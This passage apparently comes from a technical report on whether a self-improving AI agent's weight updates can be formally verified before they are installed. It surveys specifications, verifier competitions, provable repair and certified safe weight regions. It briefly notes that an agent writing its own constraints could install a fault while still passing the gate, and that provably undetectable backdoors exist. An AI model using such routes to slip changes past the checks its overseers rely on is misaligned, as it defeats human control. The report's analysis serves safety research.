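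Such results depend on the mathematical model, and above all on how precisely the transformer calculates. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) examines simplified transformers that accept or reject texts, and its results hold for fixed precision. The paper considers whether a transformer accepts any text at all, and whether two transformers accept the same texts. An algorithm can settle both questions, but under standard assumptions its running time can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the transformer. This is because a transformer whose size grows only moderately with *N* can count to 2 to the power 2ᴺ, which is about 10¹⁹ for *N* = 6, and the shortest text it accepts may be of similar length. Limiting the length of prompts makes the problem finite, but still far too large for brute force.

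Verifiers for networks, like gates for code, can save time by giving up completeness. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) discuss verifiers that replace the exact set of a transformer's possible outputs with a simpler, larger set that is certain to contain it. If the larger set includes no forbidden output, neither does the real one. If the larger set does include one, the real set may not, and Liu and colleagues note that such false alarms are frequent. Theory alone does not rule out a gate for weight changes if the gate may reject some good ones, but how large a network these verifiers can handle has to be determined by experiment.

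### Structure

Programmers divide code into modules and state what each module must do for the others. A type fixes what kind of value a function takes and returns. A contract, such as the specification of the archive agent's search routine, adds conditions. Suppose someone has proved that the rest of the harness works with any routine that meets this contract. If the agent replaces the routine, it only has to prove that the new one meets the contract. The proof about the rest of the harness, which may be a hundred times longer, still holds and does not need rechecking.

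A network has layers, but there are normally no contracts between them. Each layer passes a list of numbers to the next, and training adjusts all the layers together. Bollig points out that in a fully connected network, every unit takes input from all the units in the previous layer, and that small changes to a network can have significant effects. If someone changes one weight from 1 to 1.1 in the network for finding the larger number, it computes

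$$\max(1.1\,x_1-x_2,\;0)+x_2$$

On the inputs 10 and 3 it now returns 11, and it is wrong whenever *x*₁ is positive and larger than *x*₂. A typical language model uses the same matrices to produce every answer. If the archive agent fine-tunes its model to improve answers about tax, the model also uses the new weights to calculate its answers about everything else.

A wrong constant in a program can do as much damage as a bad weight change. But when code changes, a contract lets the gate check for damage in just one module, whereas after a weight change it generally has to recheck the whole network.

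This means proofs take a lot of work, but they are still possible. A verifier can check the whole network again after each change, and researchers have also certified entire regions of weights, so that a small enough change needs no new proof. Designers can also restore some structure. For example, the harness could send queries that contain the word "tax" to the fine-tuned model and all others to the old model. A short proof about the harness would then establish that the other queries are answered by the same model as before, but it would not cover the answers to queries that contain the word.

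### Specification

There is an obvious objection to the claim that weights have no specification, which is that weights are a program too. Together with the code that runs them, they turn inputs into outputs by fixed rules, and people can make precise statements about what that program does. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines a specification for a network as a pair of conditions, Φ on the input and Ψ on the output. A network *f* meets the specification if

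$$\Phi(x)\;\Rightarrow\;\Psi(f(x))\quad\text{for every input } x$$

A specification for a search routine can have exactly the same form.

Treating a file of weights as a program does leave some unsolved problems. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) describes a standard language for writing such specifications. Each specification refers to a separate file containing the network, so a verifier can check the same file that people will deploy. But ONNX, the usual format for these files, does not formally define what their contents mean. Bergsträßer and colleagues point out that, because of rounding, the result of adding several numbers on a computer can depend on the order of addition, so a proof about exact arithmetic may not hold for the program that runs. Programming languages have had the same problems, and engineers can solve them for networks too.

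For almost any network, people can write statements about its outputs that a gate could try to prove, so the premise that a weight change comes with no statement of what the network should output is too strong. The difficulty is how much these statements leave out.

The simplest one is that the network gives the right answers on a fixed list of inputs:

$$f(x_i)=y_i\quad\text{for } i=1,\dots,N$$

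Running the network on every input in a finite list proves whether it answers those inputs correctly, provided that it always gives the same output for the same input. In this sense, a test suite is a formal gate that is sound and complete for its own narrow specification. If the archive agent's new model answers 1,000 stored questions correctly, this proves that it is correct on those questions but implies nothing about any others.

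The gap closes only if the list contains every possible input, as it does in Lu's experiment. There the complete table also helped the agent search. Whenever a program failed, the checker returned an input it got wrong, and the agent then skipped every candidate that failed on any input returned so far. For programs with eight inputs, this cut the average number of checks from 1,094 to about 10, and the agent still found a correct program every time. Nobody has such a table for questions about an archive. Without one, Lu argues, a better score is not enough to show that a new version will do better in deployment. That requires a separate argument about how the test relates to real use.

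A gate could instead compare the new network with the old one, and require the same answer on every input in some region *R*:

$$f_{\text{new}}(x)=f_{\text{old}}(x)\quad\text{for every } x \text{ in } R$$

Bollig gives the example of a small network that replaces a much larger one. This kind of specification works well for the indexed search and for any weight change that should leave behaviour alone. But fine-tuning is meant to change behaviour. If *R* contains every input, the specification forbids all improvement. If *R* leaves out the inputs on which the old answers were bad, someone has to describe those inputs exactly, and a rule such as "contains the word tax" is a crude description. The new network may then do anything on the inputs that *R* leaves out, and it has to repeat every mistake of the old one on the rest.

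Other specifications bound the output over a region of inputs. The best-known is robustness, which concerns only inputs close to a reference input. Someone could prove an image classifier robust around a thousand images, but the label of a reference image might be wrong, and nearly all the photographs people will ever take lie outside the thousand regions. For text, it is unclear which inputs should count as close. "Which leases ended before 2019?" and "Which leases ended after 2019?" differ by one word and need different answers.

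Such bounds can be more useful in narrow applications. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) describes SpecTRA, a tool that derives specifications from recorded observations. Its developers tested it on networks that choose the quality of streamed video and on networks that control how fast a computer sends data. It produced 30 specifications for the video networks and one for the data-sending networks. None of the video networks met all 30, and the verifier ran out of time on some specifications. The specifications also cover only some of the possible inputs. When a network violates one, someone still has to decide whether the network or the specification is wrong, because nobody has independently established the right output.

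A bound can also apply to every input. For example, the archive agent's model might be forbidden to write out any sixteen-digit number, in case it is a payment card number. But a model that answered every question with "yes" would meet that specification.

The last candidate is a bound on the average error over all the inputs that users will send:

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(x),y)\right]$$

Here ℓ measures how bad the answer *f*(*x*) is when the right answer is *y*. This statement covers inputs that nobody has listed. But a gate can only estimate the average from a sample, so it can prove the bound only with high probability and assuming the sample is representative.

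Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, give a rule for accepting changes on this basis. All candidates must come from a family of networks chosen in advance, whose capacity is at most *K*. Capacity here means the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. If the gate measures errors on *n* validation examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ every measured error in the family lies within ε of the true one, where ε is of the order of

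$$\sqrt{\frac{K+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The rule accepts a change only if the measured error falls by at least 2ε + τ. The measurements for the old and new networks can each be off by up to ε, so the true average error must have fallen by at least τ.

The gate can reuse the same examples for any number of changes, but it needs a great many. For ReLU networks, Wang and colleagues suggest bounding the capacity by a multiple of *W* log *W*, where *W* is the number of weights. With a million weights and an ε of 0.01, the gate would need about 140 billion examples, ignoring constant factors. A gate that draws fresh examples for each decision, like the Statistical Gödel Machine, needs far fewer each time.

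Both kinds of gate rely on examples coming independently from one fixed distribution, but people change what they ask, partly in response to what a system can do. An average can also hide rare failures. If the archive agent's model is wrong on one question in 10,000, its average is excellent, even if all the errors concern the same client. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone can alter certain networks in ways that no efficient inspection would reveal. For open-ended answers, someone must first define ℓ, a formula for how good an answer is, which is much the same problem as writing the missing specification.

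Wang and colleagues also show that an agent can have a valid proof for every change and still fail, if the statement it proves is badly chosen. Their theoretical agent makes a change only if it can prove that the change will immediately raise its utility. If that utility rewards both a better fit to past data and greater capacity, the agent can in some cases keep proving that it should expand until no fixed amount of data is enough to guarantee reliable learning. This particular failure comes from changes to the architecture, because retraining the weights of a fixed architecture does not raise its capacity.

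### Which explanation carries the argument

Undecidability and complexity limit gates for code as much as gates for weights, so the difference must come from structure or specification. Two hypothetical changes help to distinguish the effect of structure from that of specification.

The archive agent's fine-tuned model could be written out as an ordinary program, with every weight as a constant. The program would be in a language with a defined meaning, but this would not help a gate judge it, because there would still be no statement of what the model should answer. If a network were trained to do the work of the search routine, the change would be to weights, but the routine's contract would still apply, so there would be an exact statement to prove. The proof may take too much computation, since the network has no modules that would let a verifier split it into parts. It is feasible for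 a small enough network, as the networks for 8-bit arithmetic showed.

The argument against formal gates for weights therefore rests mainly on the missing specification. The lack of structure matters most when a specification exists, because it makes each proof harder. But the specification is missing because of the task, whatever kind of system performs it. A hand-written program that ranked passages by their usefulness to the reader would be just as hard to specify as the language model. The problem looks specific to weights because people tend to train networks for tasks they cannot define and write code for the rest.

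## Tests of verifiers that recheck the whole network

The simplest formal gate for weights would run a verifier on the new network after every update, regardless of how the weights had changed, and accept them only if the verifier proved a fixed list of properties. This is input-space verification, in which the weights stay fixed and the proof covers every input in some set. Researchers have compared such verifiers in a public competition every year since 2020, so there is good evidence about what they can prove and for how large a network.

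### Bounds first, then cases

The leading verifiers start with bound propagation. They use the range of each input to calculate a range for each unit in the first layer that is certain to contain the unit's value. They then use those ranges to bound the second layer, and so on up to the output. If every value in the final range meets the specification, the specification is proved. If not, it may still hold, because the calculated range is usually wider than the real one.

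Bollig's small network for finding the larger of two numbers shows where the extra width comes from. Written out with its three ReLU units, it computes

$$y=\max(x_1-x_2,0)+\max(x_2,0)-\max(-x_2,0)$$

Suppose the gate requires a proof that *y* never exceeds 1.2 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The true maximum is 1. The first unit's output lies between 0 and 2, and the outputs of the other two lie between 0 and 1, so simple ranges allow *y* to reach 2 + 1 − 0 = 3. But the first two units can't reach their maximums together, because the first outputs 2 only if *x*₂ is −1 and the second outputs 1 only if *x*₂ is 1. Simple ranges don't capture this connection. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods of this family "can make stupid mistakes" but also that they work well in practice.

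Linear bound propagation, as in a method called CROWN, keeps some of the connection by using straight lines as bounds. If the input *z* of a unit lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, then for any slope α from 0 to 1,

$$\alpha z\;\le\;\max(z,0)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

When the verifier adds these lines for the three units, much of *x*₂ cancels. With α = 0 the result is *y* ≤ *x*₁/2 + 3/2, so *y* is at most 2. This bound is closer, but still above 1.2.

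The next step is branch and bound. The verifier picks a unit that could be active or inactive, splits the problem into those two cases, and bounds each case again:

- If *x*₁ is less than *x*₂, the first unit outputs 0 and the bound on *y* falls to 1, which is low enough.
- Otherwise the first unit outputs *x*₁ − *x*₂ and the bound is 1.5, so the verifier splits again on the sign of *x*₂. That settles the other two units. Either way *y* equals *x*₁, which is at most 1.

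Three cases complete the proof instead of eight, though on hard problems the number can still double with each undecided unit.

### The annual competition

Each instance in the VNN-COMP competition consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. A tool scores 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, 0 if it runs out of time, and −150 for a wrong answer. Related instances form a benchmark, and every benchmark counts equally towards the final score.

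*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an edition with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, which α,β-CROWN won ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. α,β-CROWN combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor, and it tunes the slopes α automatically. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers the next edition, which had 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks and 13 tools. α,β-CROWN won again, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances (94%) with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck settled 92%, PyRAT 79% and NeuralSAT 78%. Almost a third of the instances come from one benchmark of tiny networks, and without that benchmark α,β-CROWN's share is 91%.

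These are the winner's results on nine of the regular benchmarks:

| Networks | Weights | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The controller is stable | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Paraphrases get the same label | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Rules about which turn to advise | 139 | 47 | 0 |
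| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label survives slight changes to the image | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | The same | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | The same | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifiers trained for easy certification | Not given | The same | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Database and video-streaming components | 33,000–37 million | Errors stay within bounds, or a larger input gives a larger output | 194 | 0 | 0 |
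| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to one, some or all pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers who proposed these benchmarks made several of them hard on purpose. The CIFAR-100 and vision transformer benchmarks, for instance, leave out images that a simple method could already verify.

The rules for controllers come closest to what a gate for code can prove. Each ACAS Xu network takes five numbers that describe the positions and motion of two aircraft, and outputs turning advice for one of them. When researchers first verified the rules for these networks, individual proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled all 186 instances within a limit of about two minutes each. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a sister competition, with four tools and 12 benchmarks, for verifying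 a controller together with the physical system it steers.

Most of the other properties are forms of robustness, and each instance covers only the surroundings of one input, so a gate would need thousands of instances. The set of classifiers trained for easy certification gives an idea of how long this could take. Its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. One network classified 85% of the images correctly and was also provably robust on 60%. The verifier ran out of time on another 14%. Those 1,433 images alone would take a single machine more than 16 days to process one by one, and a gate that used this test would have to repeat it after every update.

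How hard a network is to verify depends less on its size than on its operations and on how many units the input region leaves undecided. VGGNet16 has about 1,800 times as many weights as the vision transformers, yet the verifier proved every VGGNet16 instance and little more than 60% of the vision transformer instances. Still, Llama 3.3, a language model that anyone can download, has 70 billion weights, 500 times as many as VGGNet16 and almost a million times as many as the vision transformers.

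The sentence classifiers are the benchmark closest to the archive agent. A language model turns a sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network uses them to classify the sentence, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. For each test sentence, the benchmark's developers generated paraphrases and drew a box around the resulting points. The proof shows that the small network gives the right label everywhere in the box. It does not cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.

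### What the gate would have to trust

A formal gate is supposed to check a proof with a small, simple program. Most tools in the competition return only a verdict, so a gate built on one of them would depend on the whole verifier being correct. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. One verifier, Marabou, already produces them.

Wrong answers are not rare. On the regular benchmarks, Ladner and colleagues count 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 10 for ACT and one for α,β-CROWN. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples, which would only lead a gate to reject a good network. A false claim of proof is worse, because the gate would accept a bad network. SobolBox, for example, sometimes declares that a property holds after searching a sample of inputs, and its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound".

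Rounding adds another source of error, because many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing network verifiers cannot certify the software that implements a network. It tests general-purpose software verifiers on the floating-point arithmetic that software uses, with 912 examples and networks of up to 170,000 weights.

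Two researchers at Stony Brook University used the coding agent Claude Code to write Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, in two months. The organisers recorded no wrong answers for it on the regular benchmarks, so an agent that improves itself could probably write a verifier for its own updates. But the competition catches an error only if another tool produces a counterexample or someone knows the right answer in advance, so a clean record doesn't establish that the verifier is sound.

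### Reusing the old proof

After a small change to code, most old proofs still hold. *Learning to Formulate* (2026), a paper about agents that design hardware and software for AI, proves that after a change to one of its designs, only the changed parts and whatever depends on them need rechecking. But in a neural network, almost everything depends on the weights. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) notes that new weights can affect the constraints that make up most of the verification problem, and that even small changes can alter which units are active.

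Incremental verification reuses what it can from the old proof. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes an earlier tool, IVAN, that reuses the case splits that worked on a related network. Suppose an update changes one weight in the network that computes the larger of two numbers, so that the first unit now receives 1.1*x*₁ − *x*₂. Without the old proof, branch and bound calculates five bounds: one for the whole problem, two after the first split and two after the second. Two of the five are too loose to prove the property. By reusing the old splits, the verifier can skip those two and calculate bounds only for the three final cases. The new bounds are 1, 1.1 and 1.1, all below 1.2, so the property still holds.

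The verifier can safely reuse the old proof's splits because the three cases cover every input whatever the weights are, and it recalculates each bound it uses. Skipping the failed bounds saves at most about half of the bound calculations, since a tree of two-way splits always has one more final case than it has splits. Good splits can save more on a hard problem, but after a large update the old splits may be poor.

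Another tool, FANC, carries bounds over from one network to several approximations of it. The method in *Learned Conflicts* instead records combinations of active and inactive units it has already ruled out, and reuses them in later checks of the same network. These records do not carry over to new weights, but they could help a gate that runs many checks on each new version.

### Comparing the old network with the new one

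Differential verification bounds the difference between two networks directly. For the same pair of small networks, linear bounds put the old output between −1 and 2 and the new one between −1 and 2.1. From these ranges alone, the outputs could differ by up to 3.1 on the same input. But the update changes the first unit's input by 0.1*x*₁, which is at most 0.1 in either direction. A ReLU unit never enlarges a difference, and the other two units are unchanged, so the outputs differ by at most 0.1.

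Two tools from 2020, ReluDiff and NeuroDiff, established the approach. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) builds on a 2025 version by Teuber and colleagues, which tracks three sets through the layers together: the possible values in the first network, those in the second, and the possible differences between them. In its worked example, the two networks are identical. Bounding each network separately still allows a difference, but the set of differences shrinks to exactly zero. The 2026 competition adopted a specification format that can refer to several networks at once, so a gate can now use a standard form for such comparisons.

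The more closely a new network must match the old one, the less the update can achieve. For example, if a classifier's score for each label moves by at most 0.1, the chosen label can change only for inputs where the old network's top two scores were within 0.2 of each other.

Proofs of equivalence are more practical for language models when the weights stay the same. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) checks whether two programs that run the same model, written in different frameworks, compute the same thing, so it checks code rather than a weight change.

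### Transformers and language models

Liu and colleagues say the verification of transformers is still at a very early stage. One reason is attention, which combines information from different parts of a text or image. A layer of a simple network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, whereas attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, then turns the resulting scores into shares that add up to 1. If the verifier bounds these operations one at a time, the bounds don't account for how the operations depend on one another, and the error grows from layer to layer.

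The vision transformers in the competition are deliberately small, with two or three layers, and label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The tools try to prove that the label stays the same after a change of 1/255 in every colour value, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, against 123 for α,β-CROWN. But the proposers had removed nearly every instance with a counterexample, so a tool that always answered "proved" would also have scored 200. Since ACT gave wrong answers on other benchmarks, its result here is weak evidence.

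Researchers have begun to apply similar methods to GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) bounds each of the model's attention heads separately, typically 4 to 20 times more tightly than CROWN does. These bounds cover what a single head computes when its input shifts slightly, but not what the model writes.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a verification that covers all of GPT-2 small, and report that they know of no earlier end-to-end verification at this size. The model represents each word piece as a list of numbers, and their method lets every number vary by a tiny amount. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million weights, the method certified 41% of cases and took about 45 minutes per case. A search for counterexamples had found none in 91% of cases, so the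 claim being checked probably also held in many of the uncertified ones.

There are two reasons to discount these certificates. First, the variation is only 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest other word piece, so the region contains no text except the prompt at its centre. For anyone who types words, running the model on that prompt would give the same information. Second, beyond the first layer, the proof relies on an error term that Zhang and colleagues estimated from samples and then doubled for GPT-2. They also derive a bound that needs no sampling, but on a small test network it was at least 75 times larger than the estimate. They found no counterexample to any certificate in 450 trials, which is reassuring but is the kind of evidence an empirical gate uses.

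Other work tests larger models or different architectures. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies layer-by-layer bounds to language models, including Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion weights. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) studies small recurrent models, which read a text one word at a time, and lets one word vary, as far back as 1,024 steps before the prediction. Simple ranges became useless for two common designs with gates that control what the model remembers, but remained useful for two designs with a simpler memory. Developers who want to verify each update might therefore consider this when choosing an architecture.

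*BEAVER* handles models of 4 to 70 billion weights by checking a single prompt instead of a region of inputs. It explores the tree of possible responses to that prompt, always extending the most probable unfinished one. Whenever a response is complete, a separate program checks whether it has the required property. The total probability of the responses that pass is a lower bound on the probability that the model behaves as required. Adding the probability of everything still unexplored gives an upper bound. Both bounds are valid whenever the search stops. The closest earlier method bounded the probability of harm only from below, so it could justify rejecting a model but not accepting one.

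In one test, a prompt counted as safe if there was at least a 90% chance that a classifier would not rate the model's response as toxic. Of 300 prompts designed to provoke toxic text, BEAVER certified 142 as safe for a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, but only one for Llama 3.3. Checking all 300 took less than 25 minutes, so a gate could repeat the test after each round of fine-tuning. *BEAVER* suggests that developers use it to decide whether a new version is fit to release.

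The certificate holds only for those prompts and those weights, and any mistakes the toxicity classifier makes carry over to it. The responses in the test had at most 32 word pieces. The number of possible responses grows so fast with length that the verifier cannot yet cover answers of several paragraphs, such as the archive agent might write.

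## Experiments that certify a weight update directly

A verifier such as α,β-CROWN checks a network after training and usually has to start again after the next update. Researchers have also tried to build the proof into the update. Some compute a weight edit that must satisfy stated constraints. Others use weight-space verification, which proves a property for every network whose weights lie in some region, and then keep later training inside that region. Both approaches have produced weight changes with valid proofs, so the claim that nobody can prove anything about weights is false. It is still unclear how much the proved properties matter.

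### Edits computed by linear programming

In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) start with a trained network that gives wrong outputs on some known inputs. They look for the smallest change to one layer that makes the output for each of those inputs meet a constraint, such as "squirrel" scoring higher than every other label.

A weight in a ReLU network affects both how large a unit's output is and whether the unit is active at all. As a weight changes, units switch on and off, which makes finding the best edit NP-hard. Sotoudeh and Thakur separate these effects by using two copies of the network. One copy keeps the old weights and only determines which units are active. The other computes the output, and the edit changes only its weights. With the active units fixed, the output at a given input is a linear function of the weights in any one layer, so linear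 programming can find the smallest edit to that layer or prove that no edit to it works.

The damaged version of Bollig's network, which computes max(1.1*x*₁ − *x*₂, 0) + *x*₂, returns 11 on the inputs 10 and 3, when the larger input is 10. Suppose the edit may change the first unit's two weights by Δ₁ and Δ₂. The unit is active on this input, so the new output is

$$(1.1+\Delta_1)\cdot 10+(-1+\Delta_2)\cdot 3+3 \;=\; 11+10\Delta_1+3\Delta_2$$

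This equals 10 if 10Δ₁ + 3Δ₂ = −1. The solution with the smallest total change is Δ₁ = −0.1 and Δ₂ = 0, which restores the original weight of 1.

However, the other copy still uses 1.1 to decide whether the unit is active. On the inputs 10 and 10.5, the unit counts as active because 11 − 10.5 is positive. The output is (10 − 10.5) + 10.5 = 10, which is wrong. As *x*₂ rises past 11, the output jumps from 10 to 11. The edit meets its one constraint exactly, but the network still gives wrong outputs on nearby inputs.

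The method can also cover infinitely many inputs. The edit does not move the boundaries between the regions in which the network is linear, and a linear function that meets a linear constraint at every corner of a region meets it everywhere inside. Constraining the corners is therefore enough. The number of corners grows quickly with dimension, so Sotoudeh and Thakur used only lines and flat two-dimensional slices.

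The largest test in "Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks" used SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights, cut down to nine classes. Before any edit, the network labelled 93.6% of ordinary images correctly, but only 18.6% of 752 photographs from a collection that image classifiers often get wrong. In seven of the ten layers tested, linear programming found an edit that corrected all 752. In two layers the solver proved that no such edit existed, and in one it ran out of time. The edit that least reduced accuracy on ordinary images lowered it by 5.3 percentage points and took eight and a half minutes to find. Fine-tuning until all 752 were right took 82 to 153 minutes and lowered that accuracy by 13 to 15 points.

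On handwritten digits, fine-tuning sometimes improved accuracy on foggy images more than an edit with a guarantee did. One edit guaranteed the right label at every point on 100 lines, each running from a clean image to a foggy copy of it. It raised accuracy on other foggy images by 43 points and lowered accuracy on clean ones by 2.4. The better of two fine-tuning runs raised accuracy on the foggy images by 60 points and lowered it on the clean ones by 3.2, but didn't guarantee the labels along the lines.

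The third test used one of the ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance. In 21 seconds, Sotoudeh and Thakur computed an edit to the last layer that enforced a safety rule throughout ten slices of the five-dimensional input space. The edit also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 other known violations and introduced no errors on 5,466 inputs that the network had handled correctly. The proof covers only the slices, so these last two results are measurements.

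Running the edited network on a finite list of inputs would prove that the edit works on them, so linear programming is useful there mainly for finding a small edit. The proof is more valuable for a line or a slice of the input space, because it covers every point and nobody can run the network on all of them.

### Later repair methods

Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, object that a small change in the weights can cause a large change in behaviour. An edit can damage correct outputs far from the input it was meant to fix, and it can undo an earlier repair. A gate could avoid undoing earlier repairs by including all earlier constraints in each new linear program, but the program would keep growing.

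Fu and Li's own tool, REASSURE, keeps the old weights and adds a small patch network. In their example, a network should never output more than 2 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1, but it outputs 2.6 when both are 0.9. The fault lies in a single region where the network is linear. In that region, the patch subtracts half of each input from the output, which lowers 2.6 to 1.7. The patch shrinks to zero just outside the region, and outputs for inputs farther away provably stay the same. An agent that improved itself this way would accumulate patches, each fixing one small region.

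*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) uses a linear program that keeps each unit active or inactive, as chosen in advance, at every listed input. In the example with the inputs 10 and 3, the first unit's sum is still positive after the edit, at 7, so the result is an ordinary network with the correct weight. The method needs neither a patch nor a second copy, and it can also enforce constraints over whole regions of inputs. *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) edits image classifiers, and sentiment classifiers based on the language model BERT, to make them provably robust around chosen inputs. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses both ordinary errors and attacks, including backdoors hidden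 in a network.

Tao and Thakur extend this line of work to current language models in *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, where they edit Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. They constrain a gradient-based score for how much each word contributed to the model's classification of a sentence. In one example, a small Llama model wrongly classified a film review as negative. They forced its word scores to stay close to those of a larger model that had classified the review correctly, and the edited model then classified it correctly too. The method can leave all but the last few layers unchanged, and the guarantee covers only the listed sentences.

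A verifier and a repair method can also alternate. The verifier finds an input that breaks the specification, the repair method corrects the network there, and the loop repeats until the verifier proves that no such input remains. In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter prove that this loop always ends for linear models and single ReLU units, under mild assumptions and if the verifier always returns the worst violation. For whole networks, it may run forever if the specification covers an unbounded set of inputs. They leave open the practical case of a bounded set. Most verifiers return any violation they find, and then even the guarantee for linear models fails, although every loop in the paper's experiments ended.

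None of these methods can check whether the constraints are good. *Incorrect by Construction* (2020) describes a way to adjust a network's weights that guarantees chosen outputs on chosen examples. It uses this method to make a digit classifier mislabel one image, with the same guarantee as a repair. An agent that wrote its own constraints could install a fault this way and supply a valid proof that the update meets them.

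### A safe region around the current weights

A repair method computes one edit for one set of constraints. A self-improving agent would more often want to train on new data and know beforehand what it cannot lose. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, define this kind of safety for a network with weights θ that already performs some task. A function φ scores each answer, with lower scores better. For example, φ could be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so that its average is the error rate. An update method *M* takes the weights and any new dataset *D*′ and returns a change to the weights. The method is δ-safe if

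$$\mathbb{E}\left[\phi\big(\theta+M(\theta,D'),\,x,\,y\big)\right]\le\delta\quad\text{for every dataset } D'$$

The average is over inputs *x* and right answers *y* from the old task. The definition sets no requirement for performance on the new task, so a method that never changes the weights is δ-safe if the network was already good enough on the old one. The definition also covers the worst possible training data, including data an attacker has chosen.

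To build such a method, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for a locally invariant domain. This is a connected region *T* of weight space that contains θ and in which every network meets the limit:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(\theta',x,y)\right]\le\delta\quad\text{for every } \theta' \text{ in } T$$

Bollig's network again gives a small example. Let the weight on *x*₁ vary, so that the network computes max(*wx*₁ − *x*₂, 0) + *x*₂. Suppose an answer is right if it is within 0.5 of the larger input, and the old task consists of the pairs (10, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 9). On the first pair the output is 10*w*, so *w* must lie between 0.95 and 1.05. Every *w* in that range also gives right answers on the other two pairs, so the range is a locally invariant domain with δ = 0.

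If training then proposes *w* = 1.1, the gate installs 1.05, the nearest value in the range. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call this projection. They mostly use boxes, which set a lower and an upper limit for each weight, so projecting an update means moving any out-of-range weight to its nearest limit. This works with any training algorithm. The agent could run the training itself, and the gate would only have to compare each weight with its two limits. If the network has learned several tasks in turn, the gate can keep the weights within the overlap of the tasks' boxes.

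Finding a good box is harder. When there are many weights, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues bound the outputs with the simple ranges used in input-space verification, but they fix the input to an example and let the weights vary. This takes at most four times as much computation as running the network. An optimiser widens the box and is penalised when the worst-case score breaks the limit. A separate calculation then certifies the finished box, so nobody has to trust the optimiser.

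The largest box is rarely the most useful, because the optimiser gains volume most easily by widening the limits on weights that hardly affect the output, while keeping the weights that the next task needs almost fixed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save several boxes during the search and later use the one that best suits the new data.

### From a sample to the old task as a whole

The verifier can check a box only on a finite sample, while the definition concerns the average over all inputs from the old task. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues allow for the difference with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one. For an error rate measured on *N* independent examples, they require

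$$\text{worst-case error on the sample}\;\le\;\delta-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

where β is the accepted probability that the guarantee is wrong. For 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, β is 0.01 and the correction is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 100}{20{,}000}}=\sqrt{\frac{4.605}{20{,}000}}\approx 0.015$$

To guarantee an error rate of at most 10% on the old task, the worst-case error on the sample must be at most 8.5%. With only 1,000 examples, it would have to be at most about 5.2%.

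Wang and colleagues' rule, by contrast, would need billions of examples for a network with a million weights, because it has to measure every network in a large family accurately. A box needs far fewer because the verifier considers the worst weights in the box separately for each example. That leaves only one number to estimate, however many networks the box contains: the share of examples that at least one of them might get wrong.

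The correction is valid only if the examples played no part in training the network or choosing the box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues state that the examples must be held out, but their printed algorithm searches for the box on the network's training data. Networks usually do better on their training data than on new examples, so a certificate based on that data could overstate performance on new examples. A gate can avoid this by certifying the finished box on fresh examples. If it saves ten boxes and may use any of them, it should also allow for ten chances of a lucky sample, which raises the correction from 0.015 to 0.019.

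### Depth, and which weights could change

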